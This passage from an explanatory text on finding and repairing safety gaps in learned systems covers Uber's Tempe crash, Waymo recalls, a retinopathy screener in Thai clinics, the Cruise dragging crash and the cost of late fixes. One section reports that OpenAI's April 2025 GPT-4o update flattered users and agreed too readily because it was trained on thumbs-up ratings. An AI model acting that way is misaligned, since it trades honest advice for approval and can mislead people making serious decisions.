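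Uber also knew about jaywalking. The company trained its operators to expect it, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely, although another passage of the NTSB's final report uses "occasionally". Brick paving on the central reservation next to the crash site looked like a footpath, despite signs telling people to use the crosswalk about 115 metres away. People at Uber therefore knew about the situation, but the software's prediction rules did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing there. This kind of gap is different from one caused by a situation that nobody had imagined.

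With jaywalkers that common, a car is almost certain to meet at least one in 50,000 trips. The gap may have stayed hidden because the software usually classified jaywalkers correctly and predicted their paths from their movement, because they waited for the car to pass, or because an operator took over. If so, the rate to use in the formula is the much lower rate at which someone crosses mid-block in front of a fast car, the software keeps reclassifying them, and the operator does not intervene.

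Earlier accidents gave little warning. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two, hitting a bent post in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator swerved. The stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years.

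### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34 percent of the time. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

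They also held that Uber should have expected inattention. People are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, and they tend to become less attentive as it improves. Until the autumn before the crash, Uber put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operator. Uber's self-driving division had a technical system safety team but no operational safety division and no formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

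Another safeguard, the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

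The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to keep them from becoming inattentive. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber regretted the crash and said it had made critical safety improvements.

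In this case the system test exposed the gap, but someone died because the test took place among people who had not agreed to take part. Uber's internal audit recommended that all software be required to pass both offline tests and a set of test-track exercises before going on the road. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, to test Volvo's standard braking. Uber already used motorised dummies on its own closed course to train operators to look out for jaywalkers.

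## How gaps come to light in live operation

If the braking car passes its system tests without encountering a child and the company sells several thousand, a child will probably step out in front of one before long. The company learns of the gap only if an engineer hears about the failure and investigates the cause.

The fullest public record of such discoveries concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. When Waymo decides that its driving software has a safety defect, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes the report.

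### More miles, new roads and larger fleets

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation because of a single media report of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once every 2 million miles, such as the child in fog in the earlier example, comes up about once a week.

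A company's cars also meet new situations when they move to new roads. In November 2025, Waymo first offered the public driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). By April 2026, its cars were driving into freeway construction zones.

A gap can also stay hidden until the season changes. Cars tested on American roads in July encounter few school buses because most schools are on holiday, so a fault in how the cars respond to them may not appear until September.

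Some situations arise only with a large fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had therefore planned for dark traffic lights, but it called this combination of circumstances a novel challenge. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock. Hundreds of simultaneous requests for confirmation could overwhelm the remote staff, and a test with a handful of cars would not reveal this.

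### Six recalls since May 2025

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth, and two more followed in November. The table lists the six most recent. Waymo owns all its cars and installs new software itself, so a recall of this kind does not require taking a car to a garage.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Interim measure | Remedy |
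|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | None in the filing | New software in every car by 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | None in the filing | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads, then drove into it | Limits on where and in what weather the cars drive | Still in development at the time of filing |
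| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving | New software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips | Still in development in late November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after a police officer had signalled them to stop | None known | New software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

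A company may issue a recall long after it discovers the problem. NHTSA began asking Waymo about collisions with barriers in May 2024 and soon listed seven, the first from December 2022. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo stated that its internal safety processes had already identified the problem and that updates were in progress. It released the decisive update in November 2024, 23 months after the first collision, and made the recall official in May 2025. Waymo also told the agency about nine more collisions. The last happened on 11 December 2024, a month after the update's release, when some cars had not yet received it. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, which does not mean that it eliminated them.

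### The school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but some then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the mechanism in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car moved off to clear the path. The feature had not caused this before the release, so the fault came from combining it with the new predictions, much like the component interactions that the spacecraft engineers kept discovering in testing.

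Several parties independently noticed that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first. That month the Atlanta television station WXIA aired video of a Waymo car driving round a bus, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported. The incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation also took place on 22 September, but that car stopped, while the one in Waymo's filing slowed to 5 miles an hour, so these may be different events. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in such cases.

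The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of those six happened before the August release, that release's change in predictions cannot explain them.

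On 20 November the Austin district asked Waymo to stay off local roads while students were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). He also said that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the new software had reached every car. Waymo's filing linked only 12 citations to the behaviour it had fixed, so the software change probably removed one of several causes.

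The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another case, from January 2026, in which an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Because of the worker's answer, Waymo's own records would have made this look like an ordinary drive past a parked bus, but the bus had outside cameras, including some on its stop arms to record drivers who fail to stop.

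On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents in its investigation dated from after the software update. That does not mean the cars had become worse, since the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy, almost a year had passed since, and the fleet had grown. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Even so, its cars kept passing school buses for months after Waymo considered the problem fixed.

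### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) suggests that the gap was more in the required response than in detection. If so, adding thousands of flood images to the training data would not help much, because the car would recognise the water and still continue. But the software may have misjudged the water's depth, in which case more data could help.

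The same day, Waymo restricted its cars from driving in more of the weather conditions and on more of the roads where they might meet a flood at speed. In effect, it narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) until it could repair the software. Waymo applied the restrictions to the whole fleet within hours, but this approach depends on predicting where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

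### Construction zones and closed lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane and entered the construction area. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

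Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and its internal safety committee reviewed the events. The filing does not explain how the committee learned of them, but at least one passenger could have reported what happened. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his taxi sped up through a construction zone with police in pursuit, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

The June software recognized construction zones better, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video of the second incident spread widely on social media, according to The Straits Times' *California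 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips elsewhere too.

Waymo told NHTSA of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Rivers notes that the recall seems to cover the entire driverless fleet.

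Groups of cars made the same mistake at the same place on 18 May and again on 5 November. Human drivers have different habits, so one driver's error at a badly marked closure is a poor predictor of what the next driver will do, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat each other's errors. This repetition makes a gap more dangerous while it lasts, but an error made by seven cars in one construction zone is also harder to dismiss as chance.

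### A police officer hidden by traffic

The second recall of November 2026 concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The most detailed description is in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car news site AutoSpies. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. An NHTSA crash report from Austin that month, probably about the same collision, lists a speed of 8 miles an hour and no reported injuries.

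Police had described the general problem earlier. In December 2025, the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) summarised interviews with officers from Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco and reported that self-driving cars had trouble with lane closures and police hand signals. A San Francisco officer told PERF that a Waymo car had stopped for a motorcycle officer at an intersection, then driven round him into a lane reserved for a motorcade.

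Waymo had installed the new software in every car by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too early to know whether the problem will return.

### What a filing leaves open

A recall filing rarely shows how a gap arose. Waymo's engineers may never have specified the situation, may have specified it but trained the software on too few examples, or may have had both the requirement and the data and still built software that handled the situation badly. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause in that field in any of the four filings from May 2025 to June 2026. For the barrier collisions, it wrote only that they were due to how the software detected the object or responded to it.

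When Waymo launched its freeway service, an engineering director told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, so neither was a complete surprise. The team may have missed narrower cases, such as a gap between cones that is wide enough for a car, or an officer who disappears behind a lorry after giving a signal. The engineer who wondered whether the data held "enough variety of children" had the same difficulty identifying specific cases within a known category.

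NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for more than the recall form requires. It asked how Waymo first learned of each school-bus incident, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and what had caused the behaviour. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a failure rate.

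### Safer on average, with gaps

None of this makes Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers. In late 2025 the company reported 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR noted that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer. In a later comparison covering 170 million miles, Waymo reported that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data, published in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that crashes per million miles are falling, although crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as Waymo put more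 cars on the road.

These differences are large and hold over many miles, and a passenger or pedestrian has good reason to care more about them than about any single recall. But these averages count only crashes, and they can hide a rare situation, as a component test's score can. Waymo reported no collision in any of the school-bus cases it linked to the August release, so those cases did not change its crash rate, and a company that watched only that rate would have had no reason to look at school buses.

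### Blurred photographs in Thai clinics

People may use a medical product in conditions that its developers did not have in mind. Google trained a component to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, and it performed about as well as specialists in tests on stored images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019 for their paper *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

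The system refused to grade photographs that fell below a quality threshold. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 percent. A good photograph needs a dark room so that the patient's pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean taking another day off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see nothing wrong in part of a rejected image. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

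The component worked as its developers intended, since refusing a blurred image is safer than guessing. But they had made a wrong domain assumption, that clinics would supply photographs as clear as those in the training data. The nurses discovered this within days of starting, and a developer might have discovered it sooner by spending a morning in one of the clinics. The study dates from an early trial, so the 21 percent figure doesn't show how such systems perform now.

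### When nobody records the true outcome

A missed case of disease is much easier to overlook than a rejected photograph, which leaves the nurse with a patient waiting. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the system flags 80 of them. A specialist examines those 80 and confirms the disease in 60, but nobody examines the other 920. If five of the 920 have the disease, the system has missed 5 of 65 cases, or about 8 percent. If 40 of them have it, the system has missed 40 of 100, but the clinic's records are the same as if it had missed five.

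In general, with TP for the sick people the system flags and FN for the sick people it clears,

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

The specialist's examinations give TP, but FN remains unknown unless someone also examines people the system has cleared. Examining a random 100 of the 920 would find about four cases if 40 were sick, and most likely one or none if five were. Clinics have reason not to do this, because it takes the time of scarce specialists for patients who have just been cleared. Without such checks, a missed case comes to light only when the patient returns with worse eyesight, perhaps years later and at another hospital, where no one connects it with the screening.

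The pedestrian detector has the same blind spot. If it misses a child waiting at the kerb, the car drives on, as it should, and its log shows an empty pavement. Engineers who search the log for hard braking or low confidence will not find the event. They need a source independent of the detector, such as another sensor or a person who watches a sample of the recordings. School buses happened to have such a source on their stop arms. Most kerbs have nothing comparable, so the school-bus problem may be well documented partly because it was unusually easy to document.

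### Recording approval instead

A company can also record an outcome for every user but choose the wrong outcome to record. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they expressed doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI called this excessive agreement "sycophancy", and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through the company's checks.

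The update had passed OpenAI's stored tests, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurements to support their impression. Given the good results elsewhere, the company released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

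Training probably contributed to the problem. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The ratings, and to some extent the user trial, therefore measured approval, but the requirement was honest and useful advice. A larger trial of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

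Users made the problem obvious within days. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. The problem came to light much faster than those with the barriers or the school buses because it appeared in plain text to a very large number of people, many of whom posted it online.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company wrote that its safety work had not concentrated on people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier. Flattery does little harm in an answer about a holiday plan, but it can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to testers who report that something feels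 wrong, even when the measurements look good.

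## What late discovery costs

Software engineers have long taught that faults found late cost far more to fix than faults found early, and that mistakes in the requirements are the worst case. Rewording one sentence of a specification takes minutes before anyone has built on it. After release, the same change can mean altering hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests. For a learned component, it can also require new data, retraining and another round of system tests.

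### Does a late fix cost a hundred times more?

The best-known figures come from a 1981 book by the American software engineer Barry Boehm. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold between the requirements stage and delivery. The increase was much smaller on small projects. Boehm's data on large systems came from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim's sources and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. Nobody can now check the original data points, and for two of the four companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money. They also examined a later paper that listed nine supposed studies of the effect. Only Boehm's used real project data. Four of the others were invented examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

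Other evidence is mixed. Participants from Toshiba and IBM at a series of workshops reported that fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as they did early on, but did not provide the data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late on.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the stages at which each fault arose and was removed. For each stage of removal, the researchers divided the time spent by the number of faults removed. The table gives some of the medians.

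| Origin of the mistake | Removed in a review at the same stage | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the whole analysis was threefold, for planning mistakes that developers found during unit testing.

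This is good evidence against a universal law, but the projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. All followed the Team Software Process, a method that the employer of two of the four researchers had developed to remove faults early. The data also stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, so their own data should have shown a similar effect. That is a fair answer for programming time, but a recall or an injury can occur only after people start using the product.

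The median is also a poor guide to the rare fault that takes a long time to fix. For requirements mistakes found in system testing, the median fix took 24 minutes, but at least a quarter took 108 minutes or more. The researchers did not separate serious faults from trivial ones, and about a quarter of all the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

Boehm's figures therefore show at most that late fixes were very expensive on some large projects in the 1970s, and the newer study shows that they need not be on small, disciplined ones. Neither covers the repair of a learned component. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues still apply the rule to machine learning in *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), calling it "well known" but offering no measurements of their own.

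### Repairing a learned component

Suppose the braking car fails to stop for a child and an engineer finds the recording. The table lists what the team then has to do and compares it with a one-line correction to hand-written code.

| Step | In the braking car | Would a one-line code fix skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Replay the recording and confirm that the detector missed the child | No |
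| Name the missing situation | Find out whether height, posture, fog or the surroundings caused the miss | No, but the faulty line usually shows the cause |
| Revise the requirement | Add children to the written requirements and the data requirements | Only the data requirements |
| Collect and label examples | Record children of different ages in different conditions, and mark them | Yes, apart from a few test cases |
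| Retrain | Fit the detector to the old and new images together | Yes |
| Check for lost abilities | Test whether the new detector still finds everyone the old one found | No, but the check can be narrower |
| Repeat system validation | Drive the assembled car in simulation, on a track and on the road | No, but fewer tests may be enough |
| Release | Install the new software in every car | No |

Identifying the situation that caused a failure is harder with a learned component than with hand-written code. A programmer who traces a missed child through hand-written code will find the condition "adult proportions", which explains the failure. An engineer with a learned detector has only the one missed child, who may have been small, wearing a dark coat and running between parked cars. The team has to vary these features one at a time to find out which of them matter. If it picks the wrong ones,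 it will collect the wrong images.

Collecting data can take longest when the situation is rare. In the earlier example, a million recorded pedestrians included about 200 children in fog. By the rule of three, the team needs about 300 independent examples without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the new detector misses fewer than 1 percent of these children. At that rate, the team would have to record about 1.5 million pedestrians for the test alone. It can shorten the search by sending cars to schools on foggy mornings, which it could have done before release if someone had thought to test for children in fog.

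Sometimes the team also has to replace its data. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe models meant to detect Covid-19 in chest scans. The developers had used scans of children as the healthy comparison group, so the models learned to tell adults from children. To fix the models, the developers needed scans of healthy adults, because changing the code alone would not have worked.

Retraining can change how the detector handles any image, because the same weights process all of them. Suppose the team tests the old and new detectors on 9,800 adults and 200 children. The old one misses 1 percent of the adults (98) and half of the children (100). The new one misses 1.2 percent of the adults (about 118) and a tenth of the children (20). The total falls from 198 to about 138, but the new detector misses about 20 more adults. A test that reports only the total would hide that increase from whoever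 decides whether to release the new detector.

If an update caused the problem, a team can avoid much of this work by going back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That won't help if no version of the detector has ever recognised children. Other gaps are in the hand-written rules around a learned component, and engineers may be able to fix those without retraining. Uber made this kind of change when it decided to keep a pedestrian's tracking history.

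Companies seldom publish how long each step takes. Their recall filings give a few total durations, such as the 23 months between the first barrier collision and Waymo's decisive update, but don't separate time spent on data and training from time spent on tests.

### Requirements debt

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for work that a team puts off and must do later, usually with extra effort. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) applies the idea to requirements that have become incomplete, inconsistent or outdated. Between March and June 2025, Saeeda and Abraham held interviews of about an hour each with 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception systems for vehicles.

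They found that teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they update the documents, so the written requirements no longer describe what the system does. The acceptance criteria, the conditions a component must meet before release, also go out of date. New versions arrive faster than the team can validate them, so unvalidated versions build up.

A repair can be lost unnoticed if the acceptance criteria aren't updated. Suppose the braking car's detector must find 98 percent of all pedestrians in a test set. The original detector passed this test despite missing children, the repaired one passes too, and a later version that misses children again could also pass. To prevent this, the team has to add a separate threshold for children and keep their images in the permanent test set. One of the interviewed engineers thought a loss of performance was acceptable if a more important improvement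 justified it, but a team can make that judgment only if it measures the loss.

Because of the backlog, the new detector must either wait behind earlier changes or go ahead of them and delay them further. Another interviewee said that safety tests once common to Europe are now being adjusted for each country. A carmaker that finds the gap after release may therefore have to validate the repair for several national versions of the product, whereas before release it might have had only one version to validate.

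Saeeda and Abraham explain how such costs can arise but do not measure them, leaving the cost of repaying requirements debt to future research. They inferred many of the links between changing requirements and debt from the interviewees' accounts. Some of the pressures are still speculative, such as the future move to quantum computers that one interviewee had in mind.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

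On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. No one was in the car, which was operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator. Stanford CIS (2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The safety engineer Philip Koopman combined the two reports into a single timeline. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) recommends assuming that both put Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

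The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk while the car is accelerating |
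| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan point to a collision, but the software does not consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her, and afterwards recognises her only intermittently |
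| −0.78 | The impact throws her into the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software detects something in the road and sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour and records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and begins to stop the car |
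| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with the woman underneath |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly based on where the other road user had struck the car. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. After a side impact, it would pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic.

The software used the object's last tracked position to work out where the impact had happened. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

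The car reached 7.7 miles an hour while dragging her. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The software had not recognised that anyone was underneath when the car stopped. The car stopped because its wheels were turning unequally, and if they had not been, it might have driven on for up to 100 feet.

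Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the machine may have behaved as specified while the requirement failed, because of a false domain assumption that a person's last tracked position shows where the car hit them. That assumption can fail when someone is lying on the road. Cruise staff later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

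Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how road users would move, but the published reports do not establish that the component that misread the collision was machine-learned, so the crash does not prove that training data were missing. As in Tempe, the gap involved both perception and the rules for acting on what the system perceived.

Investigators differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. Koopman cites a calculation from Exponent's analysis that braking when she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The dragging is less disputed, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already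 moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely.

### What Cruise needed to find out

Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to establish how often the same thing could happen again, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November. On 26 October the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It paused its driverless fleet the same day.

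At those rates, a team has only a 1 to 10 percent chance of meeting the problem in a million test miles, according to the formula for rare encounters. Cruise had driven more than five million miles, which raises the chance to between 5 and 39 percent. The recall covered 950 copies of the driverless software, in versions dating back to October 2021, so vehicles may have been running with the weakness for almost two years.

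By the time Cruise filed the recall, it had written new software and installed it in its supervised test cars. The company said this software would have kept the car in place after the collision. The technical repair had therefore taken about a month, much less time than the company needed to recover.

### The cost of the gap and the cost of silence

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company met several regulators that day and tried to play them a video of the whole event. According to Quinn Emanuel, poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Journalists saw a shorter video that left out the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it.

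California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing what the car did after its first stop. The table separates the consequences by cause, as far as the evidence allows.

| Consequence | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The additional injuries from the dragging | Technical gap |
| Three-week review, new software and recall | Technical gap |
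| Suspension of the California permit | Largely incomplete disclosure |
| Pause of driverless service nationwide | Both |
| $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight by NHTSA | Incomplete disclosure |
| $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge | Incomplete disclosure |
| $75,000 offered to settle with California's utilities regulator | Incomplete disclosure |
| Departure of senior managers | Largely incomplete disclosure |
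| Dismissal of 24 percent of the staff, and the end of the robotaxi business | Both, along with other causes |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, and all concern what Cruise told the authorities. NHTSA imposed its penalty for incomplete crash reports. It discovered the omission when it watched a video it had requested from Cruise.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise employees had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and a lack of coordination. Cruise later admitted, as part of an agreement to defer prosecution, that it had submitted a false record meant to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

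The suspension is harder to attribute to a single cause. Quinn Emanuel called it a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. But the company would probably have faced some restrictions even if it had been open from the start. NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. When Cruise paused its fleet nationwide, it cited its estimate of the risk as well as the suspension and the need to improve trust.

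The company soon stopped its supervised and manual driving too. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive had resigned, nine executives had lost their jobs and Cruise had cancelled its expansion plans. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and its aftermath set Cruise back more than a year against its competitors, but nobody can say whether General Motors would have kept the business going if the crash had not happened.

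### Do remote updates make late repair cheap?

Robotaxi companies update their cars remotely, so a late repair might seem to cost little more than an early one. Menzies and colleagues suggest that fast distribution may be one reason late fixes to ordinary software have become cheaper. Facebook, for example, could distribute a new version of its program to its servers in 30 minutes every day.

On 23 March 2023, one of Cruise's cars ran into the back of an articulated bus. The bus had pulled out in front of the car, and its rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and pulling the rear along, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Cruise had updated all 300 affected vehicles by 25 March, two days after the crash, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April.

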